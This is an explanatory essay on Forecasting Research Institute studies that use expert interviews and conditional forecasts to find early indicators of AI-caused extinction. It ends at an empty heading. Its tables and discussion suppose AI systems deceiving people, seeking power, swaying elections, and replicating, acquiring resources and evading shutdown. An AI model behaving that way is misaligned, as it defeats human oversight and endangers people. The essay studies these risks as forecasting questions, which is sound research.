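Forecasters studied how one event would change the chances of another long before Metaculus existed. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed *cross-impact analysis* in 1966 and first used it in a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift, as Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994). Each card described a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and the back of the card listed how it would change the chances of other events. Later versions used a computer and took the probabilities from experts. Another forerunner of conditional trees is the *question cluster*, an idea of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the conditional trees study. A question cluster is a set of short-range questions that together bear on a larger question nobody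 can score yet. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone forecasts five years ahead much better than chance, which is a good reason to ask short-range questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* adds that such questions help only if the events are real precursors of the long-run danger, and proposes that forecasting tournaments reward people for finding them.

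FRI tried to find precursors of that kind by interviewing experts. The milestone in its study was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, not the arrival of a particular level of AI. Some of the indicators concern how fast AI develops, but every score below measures how much an indicator would reduce uncertainty about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues did most of the work between May 2022 and October 2023 and ran a final survey in early 2024.

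### The interviews

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, recruited through the researchers' funder and their own contacts. The researchers sought a mix of timelines and risk estimates, but 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10 percent, and only one put it below 1 percent. By comparison, the median expert in an earlier FRI tournament had said 3 percent. To balance the sample a little, the researchers added three superforecasters who thought the risk was low.

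The interviewers didn't ask for AI timelines directly, though the conversations suggested that people who expected rapid progress also tended to worry more. The interviewers originally planned to ask everyone about events by 2030, 2050 and 2070, but those dates worked badly for people with short timelines, so they started letting each person choose their own dates.

Each interview began with the interviewee estimating the extinction risk and naming the main forces behind it. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10 percent likely to happen by the first date and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, or a combination, added some detail and estimated the extinction risk if it happened. They did the same for the second and third dates, so that the three events formed a sequence of increasing risk. On average, the chosen events multiplied the estimated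 risk by 1.89. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

Interviewees could apply the 10 percent rule on the assumption that the previous event had already happened, so an event at the third date might have a chance of only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. In its later surveys, however, FRI had each question rated on its own. The interviewers also didn't ask how likely each event was, and later regretted it. Without that number, they couldn't calculate the value of information during the interview and steer people away from poor choices.

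The interviewees leaned towards dramatic, unlikely events. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the 10 percent threshold was too low. People may fix on the number they hear, when they would do better to consider more probable events. Experts also sometimes think disasters in their own field are more likely than superforecasters do, so an event that barely meets an expert's threshold can seem very unlikely to the forecaster who later rates it. The researchers suggest trying interviews that start at the latest date and work backwards, though they don't know whether this would produce better indicators.

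A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions, or nearly so: an appendix marks 15 of the 75 as not completed. The writing could change an idea a good deal. One expert had suggested AI systems that buy goods and services on their own, worth more than $1 million a year. The finished question resolves "yes" if any of three things happens by 2030:

- an executive at a company with at least $500 million in revenue says that AI does 40 percent of its purchasing autonomously
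- a survey of chief executives finds that AI does 10 percent of purchasing at S&P 500 companies without direct human involvement
- autonomous purchasing products reach $10 billion in revenue or a million users

All of these are far beyond the expert's $1 million.

In another case, turning an expert's idea into a question may have weakened it. The expert had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of control over their own lives, followed by a feeble response. The resulting question, "administrative disempowerment", can be satisfied by any one of five conditions and doesn't require a feeble response. One condition is that AI systems in some country cut off more than 10 percent of the population from parts of the internet for three months. Automated censorship by an authoritarian government could arguably meet it. Two respondents could therefore picture very different events, one alarming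 and the other rather familiar.

### From 75 questions to 13

Spending 20 minutes on each of the 75 questions would have taken too long, so FRI screened them first. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the extinction risk below 1 percent, spent about a minute on each question. They estimated how likely its indicator was and what the extinction risk would be if it occurred. Five of FRI's staff and collaborators, who knew the worried experts' views well, ranked the questions as they thought those experts would.

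The stand-ins were poor substitutes for real experts. For the 2030 questions, their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the ones that experts later gave. The question on autonomous purchasing, which FRI had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

The screening left eleven questions from the interviews, including two chosen at random from the bottom half, and FRI added two popular questions from Metaculus. In July 2023 the same eight superforecasters took the main survey, spending about 20 minutes on each question. They could revise their answers at the end of each part. Eleven experts took a shorter version with three or six questions chosen at random, so only four to six experts answered each question. Seven of the superforecasters later took another survey with eight more questions from forecasting platforms and two more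 from the interviews.

These are the scores for ten of the thirteen interview questions, as a percentage of the maximum. The other three concern AI progress and come later.

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response does little | 2050 | 6.34 | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Developers shut down an AI system for seeking power | 2050 | 1.59 | 3.00 |
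| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| A leading company's AI system deceives people | 2030 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| AI becomes involved in nuclear weapons control | 2030 | 0.68 | not asked |
| AI spending is high, AI looks hard to make safe, politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54 | 10.19 |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37 | 14.71 |
| AI arms race with no clear winner | 2030 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
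| Social institutions decline | 2050 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Most of these numbers are small. The superforecasters' best indicator, which would not be known until 2050, would remove about a sixteenth of their uncertainty. Across all the questions they rated, including the two from Metaculus, the experts expected to learn much more from the later ones (5.9 percent on average) than from the 2030 ones (0.63 percent). The difference (p = .043) remained after the removal of any one question or respondent. The experts thus expected the events of this decade to tell them very little, which is discouraging for anyone who wants early warning.

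The question with the highest expert score was whether aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably does what its developers intend, will exist by 2070. If it doesn't, the two groups would update in opposite directions. The experts would on average multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5, presumably because they picture a world with dangerous AGI and no safe kind. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all.

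The same warning sign can give a forecaster reasons both to raise and to lower their estimate of risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study online, a reader was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with administrative disempowerment as without it. An incident like that might also frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that very few experts had answered, and that the experts might not expect this particular kind of harm to provoke a useful response. If a forecaster thinks the bad news and the good reaction would cancel out, the indicator has no value of information, even though the event would be very important. A low score can therefore mean either that an event wouldn't matter or that its effects would offset each other.

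### How one answer made the top score

The superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment an average probability of 16 percent and an average relative risk of 13.4. No coherent forecaster could give both estimates, because an indicator with a 16 percent probability can have a relative risk of at most 1 / 0.16, or 6.25.

The high average relative risk comes mostly from one superforecaster, the one from the first section who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance. He would raise his forecast of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened. The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18 percent on average, but their relative risks averaged about 1. Three of them would not change their forecasts of extinction risk, and one would lower the forecast. Averaging one relative risk of 100 with seven that average about 1 gives 107 / 8, or 13.4.

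The same man's answer accounts for most of the administrative disempowerment question's score. The question would remove 25 percent of his uncertainty, but the average for all eight respondents was 3.55 percent, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5 percent. Without him, the question would fall from first to fifth among the 2030 questions.

The top question for the later dates has the same problem. The superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance that AI would kill over a million people and that there would be little response, so the relative risk can be at most about 17. But the published average is 23.2, and McCaslin and colleagues say that one strong opinion raised the score here too.

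They still defend using the ordinary average, arguing that in a group of eight, someone who looks like an outlier may represent a real faction in a larger population. This is a fair reason not to discard his answer, but it's hard to know what faction he would represent. In the screening round two months earlier, he had scored the same question, with the same wording, at 1.8 percent of maximum. He scored the pathogen question highest in that round, at 43 percent, but later cut it to 1.2 percent. FRI had finished writing that question in between, so the new wording may explain part of the drop.

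Other respondents' answers changed too. Across all respondents and all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute scores was only 0.03. Every superforecaster had given the question on deep learning revenue a score of zero in the screening, but it came second in the main survey. For the 2050 to 2070 questions, the correlation was 0.99, probably mostly because one person gave the mass-death question a huge score both times. Five of the eight raters were individually very consistent on these questions, but the correlation for the lower-scoring ones was between 0.1 and 0.4.

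McCaslin and colleagues tested whether any question had a reliably higher average than any other. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference in either group. The order of the questions in the table should therefore be given little weight. It reflects what a few people thought on one occasion, and two of the most prominent rows mostly reflect what one person thought.

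### The comparison with popular platform questions

McCaslin and colleagues concluded more firmly that the interview questions, as a group, were more informative than popular ones. Using the superforecasters' scores, they compared the thirteen interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025), though averaging the published scores gives about ten times. For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .10).

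The highest-scoring platform question, at 0.28 percent, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The lowest-scoring, both at 0.00, were whether AI would generate a full-length, high-quality film by 2028 and whether a large language model would beat a chess grandmaster. The film question had more than a thousand traders.

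The comparison favored the interview questions from the start. FRI had chosen most of them because they did well in the screening, and had relied partly on the judgment of the same eight superforecasters who scored them afterwards. It chose the platform questions mainly by how many people had answered them. People answer a question about AI films because they find it interesting, and nobody who wrote or traded on it was trying to predict extinction. McCaslin and colleagues say the result shouldn't be surprising.

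The two interview questions that FRI picked at random from the bottom half give some idea of how much the screening may have helped. They scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, averaging 0.14 percent, while the ten platform questions averaged 0.12 percent. The two random picks don't represent the whole list either, since both came from the half that the screening had rated lower, but interviewing an expert evidently didn't guarantee an informative question.

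This objection is weaker if the one-minute scores for 2030 had almost no relation to the later ones, because choosing questions by them then can't have given the interview questions much of an unfair advantage. But FRI could calculate that correlation only for questions that reached the later surveys, so we don't know how the other 62 would have done. The two lowest-scoring 2030 questions had also done badly in the screening.

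The outlier matters less here than it did for the ranking. Without his answer on administrative disempowerment, the average for the seven 2030 interview questions falls from 1.22 to about 0.78 percent, still more than six times the platform average. For the later dates, dropping the whole mass-death question cuts the ratio from about twelve, based on the published scores, to less than five.

Questions written and selected to bear on extinction are therefore probably more informative about it than questions selected for popularity. The study can't separate the effect of the interviews from that of the writing and screening. A fairer test would put platform questions through the same screening. FRI had collected 265 of them for a different part of the study, and screening them at a minute each would have taken a forecaster about four and a half hours.

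The interviews and question writing took a lot of labour, which McCaslin and colleagues name as a main limitation of their method. They recommend it in this form only for important, well-funded topics. For most purposes, they would use shorter interviews and write only one or two questions from each. They also suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the writing and filtering. Scoring thirteen questions at 20 minutes each also takes more than four hours, and the experts, who had been happy to talk for an hour, were much less willing to produce conditional probabilities.

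The interviews were expensive, but they produced questions on a different range of subjects from the platform questions. Each question could belong to several categories, and harms from AI made up 20 percent of the category labels for the interview questions but only 7 percent for the platform questions. The shares for alignment were 20 and 12 percent. McCaslin also checked 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment against existing platform questions and found that only two were wholly or mostly covered. She was the only rater and was judging her own project, but the gap is large enough that another rater would probably also find one.

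### Sixteen scenarios

Up to this point, FRI had listed indicators separately. To build a tree, it chose four of the superforecasters' leading indicators: administrative disempowerment and feasible pathogens by 2030, and mass deaths and a shutdown for power-seeking by 2050. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the sixteen scenarios, or combinations of outcomes, and the extinction risk in each scenario. The scenario probabilities had to add up to 100 percent. The spreadsheet showed the forecasters the overall risk their answers implied, so they could compare it with what they believed the overall risk to be.

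In cross-impact analysis, an expert estimates how each event affects each other event, one pair at a time, and a program multiplies the odds whenever an event occurs. Gordon describes typical studies with between 10 and 40 events. Ten events require 90 pairwise judgments, while asking about every combination would require 1,024 scenarios. But multiplying odds counts the same evidence twice when events overlap, as happened with the two coding indicators in the first section. FRI's method avoids this but covers only four indicators.

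A simplified version of the tree uses only the pathogen and mass-death indicators. The superforecasters gave a 2.82 percent chance that both would occur, in which case the extinction risk would rise from 0.94 to 6.21 percent. This branch accounts for 0.175 percentage points (2.82 percent of 6.21 percent), or nearly a fifth of the total risk. If neither indicator occurred, the risk would fall by about half. In the full tree, the risk would fall furthest, to about 30 percent of its starting level, if none of the four indicators occurred.

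The starting risk of 0.94 percent is well above the 0.25 percent in the main survey, mostly because one respondent had raised their estimate in the meantime. The way FRI combined the answers probably contributed too. For each scenario, FRI averaged the seven probabilities, separately averaged the seven extinction risks within the scenario, and then multiplied the two averages.

Suppose one forecaster gives a scenario a 1 percent chance and a 50 percent extinction risk, while another gives it a 50 percent chance and a 1 percent risk. Each thinks the scenario adds 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. Both numbers average 25.5 percent, and multiplying those averages gives 6.5 percent, thirteen times what either forecaster believes. Differences between individual estimates had a much smaller effect in FRI's data. But the changes that McCaslin and colleagues report imply that the seven respondents'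 own estimates of the total risk averaged at most about 0.8 percent, compared with the tree's 0.94 percent.

The experts never took the scenario survey. FRI also published a diagram for them, which shows three indicators side by side, each with its own effect on the group's average risk estimate of 17 percent. Administrative disempowerment would multiply that estimate by 1.9, to about 32 percent. Nobody asked the experts what they would think if two of the three occurred, so the diagram can't be read as a path from one event to the next.

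### The indicators of AI progress

Five of the questions that both groups rated are about what AI can do or how fast the industry is growing. These are the closest the study comes to indicators for AI timelines. The first, second and last came from the interviews, and the other two came from Metaculus.

| Indicator | Superforecasters: chance | Relative risk | Percent of maximum | Experts: chance | Relative risk | Percent of maximum |
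|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023 to 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68 | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| AI does purchasing autonomously by 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| AI passes a long Turing test by 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27 | 57% | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Human–machine parity by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14 | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19 |
| AI does an executive's job, or research becomes very productive, by 2050 | 21% | 1.3 | 0.26 | 46% | 1.2 | 1.12 |

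The revenue question requires revenue to grow about elevenfold over the seven years. It is the only one of the five that the superforecasters found much more informative than the experts did. One or two high scores probably lifted its average. When McCaslin and colleagues adjusted for how high each person tended to score and how much their scores varied, the question ranked slightly below average among the superforecasters.

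Human–machine parity is the study's closest condition to the arrival of AGI. It is met if a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science, in a two-hour exam set by experts who are trying to favour the humans. The experts and superforecasters in the study both thought this more likely than not by 2040, and their probabilities were seven percentage points apart. Yet the experts' score for the question was 30 times the superforecasters'. Only four experts answered, so the exact ratio means little, but the relative risks show a similar difference. If the condition were met, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction risk by 40 percent on average, while the superforecasters would barely change theirs.

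The two groups roughly agree about when such a system might arrive but disagree about what would follow. For AI to cause extinction, someone must build a very capable system, and that system or people using it must then kill nearly everyone. A superforecaster who thinks the second step is extremely unlikely may see little reason to worry even after learning that the first has happened. The date of the first step matters more to someone who takes the second seriously.

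The arithmetic also limits how well a likely indicator can score against a very unlikely milestone, even if the milestone requires it. Suppose a superforecaster gave parity by 2040 a 53 percent chance and extinction a 0.25 percent chance, and believed that extinction was impossible without parity by that date. Parity would raise the risk to only 0.47 percent, and its absence would reduce it to zero. The indicator would score about 9 percent of the maximum, leaving more than nine-tenths of the uncertainty in place. With the experts' average probabilities, the same belief would score just over 20 percent. The groups' different initial probabilities therefore explain a small part of the gap between their scores, and the rest comes from how much they would update.

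Parity could be one of the best indicators on the list if the milestone were different. Suppose the same superforecaster wants to know whether AI will be able to do almost any remote job by 2045. She keeps her 53 percent for parity by 2040, and gives the new milestone an 85 percent chance if parity arrives and a 25 percent chance if it doesn't. These last two numbers are invented but not extreme. Her overall forecast is then about 57 percent, and learning about parity would remove 29 percent of her uncertainty, around 200 times the score the superforecasters gave it for extinction.

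The study's top indicators would probably be much less informative about that milestone. If AI killed a million people, that would show it was powerful enough to do so, but it might also lead to laws that delayed further progress by years. A forecaster could easily expect about the same arrival date either way. For timelines, the important part of the question about aligned AGI is whether AGI exists, rather than whether it is aligned, which is what matters for extinction. A "yes" to the question as FRI wrote it could mean either that there is no AGI or that there is only a dangerous kind.

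So FRI's rankings don't show which indicators to watch for AI timelines, and an indicator near the bottom of its list may still be useful for that purpose. The interviews produced many candidates. About 59 percent of the 75 questions concern AI capabilities or investment, and most of them did not pass the one-minute screening. One is whether the combined speed of the world's ten fastest supercomputers will rise more than a hundredfold within a year by 2030. Another is whether forecasters and machine learning experts will give up on deep learning as a route to AGI, and a third is whether robots will take over half of the physical work in at least two industries, such as construction and mining, by 2040. To score these questions for timelines, someone would have to ask forecasters for the conditional probabilities again, using a milestone about arrival dates.

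## Conditional questions put to two groups that disagree about AI

The trees study scored experts and superforecasters separately, so it couldn't show whether an indicator would bring the two sides closer together. FRI studied this in April and May 2023 through an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree look together for evidence that could settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. The milestone was an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

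### Eight weeks of argument

FRI recruited eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and then through a wider search. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far superforecasters and AI researchers disagree in general.

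The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarize the other's view and suggest indicators.

| Group | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
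| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of policy responses to AI risk in the months just after GPT-4's release, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement very well, because each group could accurately list the other's main arguments at the end. Results were also mixed in a survey of scholars who had tried this method, described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34 percent reported some updating of beliefs, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated.

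### The conditional forecasts

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for indicators, and also considered some from the expert interviews. Every two weeks, FRI turned about eleven of the best into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They answered 33 questions this way, and four others more thoroughly, spending about an hour on each. For each question, they estimated how likely the indicator was to occur and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. FRI calculated the forecast for the case where the indicator didn't occur, and dropped thirteen sets of answers (2 percent) as incoherent.

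FRI didn't tell participants whether to consider only an indicator's effects or everything it would reveal about the world, but Rosenberg and colleagues think most did the latter. So a forecaster whose estimate rises if a government regulates AI may see regulation as a sign that AI has become frightening, rather than as harmful.

The table gives each group's median answers for its highest-scoring questions with a 2030 deadline. Percent of maximum has the same meaning as before.

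| Indicator | Sceptics: chance | Catastrophe if it occurs | Percent of maximum | Concerned: chance | Catastrophe if it occurs | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 1.15 | 30% | 28% | 0.43 |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45 | 40% | 25% | 0.00 |
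| AI intentionally sways a democratic election | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.03 | 2% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI system | 5% | 0.20% | 0.04 | 30% | 30% | 0.38 |
| US and China join a body on AI safety | 15% | 0.10% | 0.03 | 25% | 17% | 0.71 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 0.00 | 20% | 6% | 2.43 |
| Major powers at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 0.00 | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04 |
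| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 0.90 | 25% | 25% | 1.35 |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01 | 5% | 2% | 1.51 |

Each group would learn most from finding out that people like themselves had changed their minds. Even so, if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5 percent or more, the median sceptic's would rise only to 1 percent.

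Rosenberg and colleagues, who ranked the questions by raw value of information, say that apart from this, the two groups' top questions don't overlap. When the questions are ranked by percent of maximum, however, both groups' top five include the one about replication and shutdown, which comes second for the sceptics. The sceptics' score for it depended heavily on how long they spent, rising from 0.05 percent in the ten-minute version to 0.90 percent in the one-hour version.

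More time to forecast could reverse the direction of an update. In one question, participants supposed that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. In one-hour forecasts, the median was 17 percent, below the group's starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

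Six questions had no value of information for the median member of either group. They included whether American economic growth would average 4 percent from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Two others were about *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of AI systems with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Both groups thought this idea mattered, but one question required only four peer-reviewed examples, which some participants thought would be easy to produce.

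### Value of discrimination

A question can teach both sides a lot without bringing them together. *Value of discrimination* is the amount by which two people's disagreement about the milestone is expected to fall once they know whether the indicator occurred:

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if yes) + (1 − w) × D(if no)]

D is the size of the disagreement, and w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the indicator. Rosenberg and colleagues compute w from the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

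The forecaster from the first section puts automated coding by 2030 at 46 percent. She gives AI a 40 percent chance of completing six-month tasks by the end of 2027, and her forecast would become 70 percent if it does and 30 percent if it doesn't. Suppose a doubter gives AI a 10 percent chance of completing the tasks. His forecast for automated coding is 10 percent, and it would become 55 percent if AI completes them and 5 percent if it doesn't. The two disagree by 36 points now, and would disagree by 15 after a "yes" and 25 after a "no". The compromise probability of a "yes" is 0.21, so the expected gap is 0.21 × 15 + 0.79 × 25, or about 23 points. The value of discrimination is therefore about 13 points, a little over a third of their current disagreement.

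Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, not in percentage points, so that a difference between very small probabilities counts for more. Adding the divergences in both directions gives

D(a, b) = (a − b) × [ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))]

and this reproduces their published percentages for the two pairs of participants they work through. On this scale, the two coding forecasters would expect to lose 41 percent of their disagreement.

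If two people give an indicator the same probability, its value of discrimination can't be positive. Each person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, average out to their present forecast. When both people use the same weights, the expected gap between their forecasts is therefore at least as large as the present one. To bring their forecasts closer, an indicator has to be something they disagree about now but would interpret in much the same way. That excludes many questions about AI progress. In FRI's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments, and here the two groups gave the question on AI coding probabilities of 65 and 70 percent. That question's median value of discrimination was slightly negative.

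### The best question and its five percent

The question with the highest value of discrimination was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It reduced disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions. In the one-hour version, the median pair was a sceptic whom FRI calls Blake and a concerned participant whom it calls Yael.

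| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap falls to 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 percent, but the figures in the table give 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6 percent. The 5.35 percent is the fall in divergence, and they seem to have reduced the gap in points by that percentage. With either figure, about 95 percent of the disagreement would remain.

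Yael's and Blake's forecasts would move apart if METR found these abilities, because Yael's would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's would hardly change. They would move closer only if METR did not find them and Yael became less worried. Under Yael's own probability for the finding, the possible rise and fall in her forecast balance, so she expects no change on average. Under Blake's lower probability, her forecast would fall by 1.8 points on average. The small convergence therefore comes mainly from Blake's expectation that the evidence will reassure Yael. FRI has begun work on a related measure, "counterpart credences", of how far one side would move on average if the other side were right about the indicator's probability.

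The result varied a lot between pairs. The same question would remove 23 percent of the disagreement between another two participants, while some pairs would disagree more. Concerned participants didn't all agree that the finding would be bad news. It could mean that dangerous AI was closer, but also that evaluators were good enough to catch the danger in time.

The question on alignment researchers would increase disagreement the most. One concerned participant would lower their forecast from 30 percent to 15 if the researchers became less worried, and raise it to 33.8 if they didn't. The sceptic in that pair would stay at one ten-millionth of a percent either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not become less worried, their disagreement would grow by about 10 percent on average.

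### Agreement on capability, disagreement on dates

The groups nearly agreed about what AI would eventually be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

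The long delay that the sceptics expect after AI reaches such a high level seems odd, so FRI interviewed three of them again. Their reasons included that the last few percent of tasks might be both important and hard, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would take longer than software. They also thought people might choose not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group.

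FRI also asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43 percent and the sceptics' was 2 percent, and every sceptic's answer was below the lowest answer in the concerned group. This question scored 8.9 percent of the maximum for the concerned group, more than any question with a 2030 deadline, but only 0.02 percent for the sceptics. If such growth occurred, ten participants would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would do neither. Some of the eight thought that AI could produce so much growth only if humans had it under control.

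The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. For this comparison, FRI used a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) opens with the sceptics' concern about this longer period.

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
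|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100. The last row implies that the concerned group puts the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at about 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at about 30 percent.

The longer period explains only part of this convergence. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Asking about the wider set of outcomes by the same date reduces that ratio to less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, though, the wider set increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10. The longer period brings the groups closer by both measures, so much of their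 disagreement about these outcomes is over when they will happen.

### Whether better questions were possible

The disagreement may depend on things that nobody can observe by 2030. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Even assuming METR had found the dangerous abilities, the sceptics' median forecast was 1 percent and the concerned group's was 25 percent.

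In the comments on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, one reader objected to calling this a difference in worldview, arguing that the concerned participants might be making an exception for AI unless they also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Another reader replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent favours the other side. The study's questions were only about AI, so its results can't settle this.

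One question can greatly reduce a large disagreement, although FRI also argues that the two sides would probably disagree less already if such a question existed. The two coding forecasters disagree by 36 points, and a single question would be expected to remove over a third of that, because they disagree so much about what will happen by the end of 2027.

The search probably missed better questions. FRI wrote most of its questions quickly and got only ten minutes of thought on each. It never asked how people would update if several surprising things happened together. The high scores for questions about peers changing their minds also suggest this. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance that at least three of five researchers they respected would halve their risk estimates by 2030. Something would have to persuade those researchers, but the participants found no specific event that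 was as informative as the change of mind itself.

The participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their forecasts. Members of the concerned group often said that particular policies would make little difference, but several then lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

Better questions could probably have improved on 5 percent, but the sceptics' low starting point limits how much any question could have changed their minds. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't coherently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent. This limit doesn't apply to the date of a milestone such as AI displacing humans, which all but three of the sceptics expected to happen eventually. FRI didn't ask for conditional forecasts of that date, so the weak results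 for catastrophe don't show that near-term indicators would also fail to narrow a disagreement about timelines.

### Different trees for different people

In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman (a co-author of the study) and Agrawal suggest another reason for the low scores. FRI gave everyone the same list of questions, but people who disagree often divide the world into different basic concepts, which Hickman and Agrawal call "primitives". Someone with a single idea of "institutional competence", for example, needs fewer questions than someone who judges a government's competence separately in each crisis.

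They propose that each person build her own tree and then assign her own probabilities to the events on the other person's. The two can then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters or how closely it is connected to other events. Either may also find an event on the other's tree that she had never considered.

The participants in FRI's study seemed to have different trees. Sceptics tended to list steps that must all happen for humanity to die out, such as someone building a superintelligence and it then turning hostile. Concerned participants tended to list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose a forecaster considers four steps to extinction and gives each a 30 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her estimate of the extinction risk is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. She then fills in someone else's tree, in which survival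 requires three successes, and gives each a 90 percent chance, again assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her estimate is now 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. None of her answers looks extreme, but the two totals can't both be right, so she has to work out which steps she misjudged.

Separate trees would make it harder to rank questions for a whole group, as FRI did, but any pair of people could still calculate the value of discrimination for a question from either tree. Hickman and Agrawal report only a small trial of related ideas, at the forecasting conference Manifest in 2023. Half the room wrote indicators for a hard question, such as what share of married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them by making forecasts. Based on those forecasts, indicators from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 were more informative on average than those written by people. The trial did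 not test whether people who disagree learn more by exchanging trees.

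## What happened when indicators came true

A conditional forecast is also a prediction of how the forecaster will change her mind once the indicator resolves. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants for new forecasts of extinction after the 2030 questions resolve, and comparing these with the conditional forecasts they gave in advance. An indicator in another FRI study came true much sooner.

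### An indicator that arrived years early

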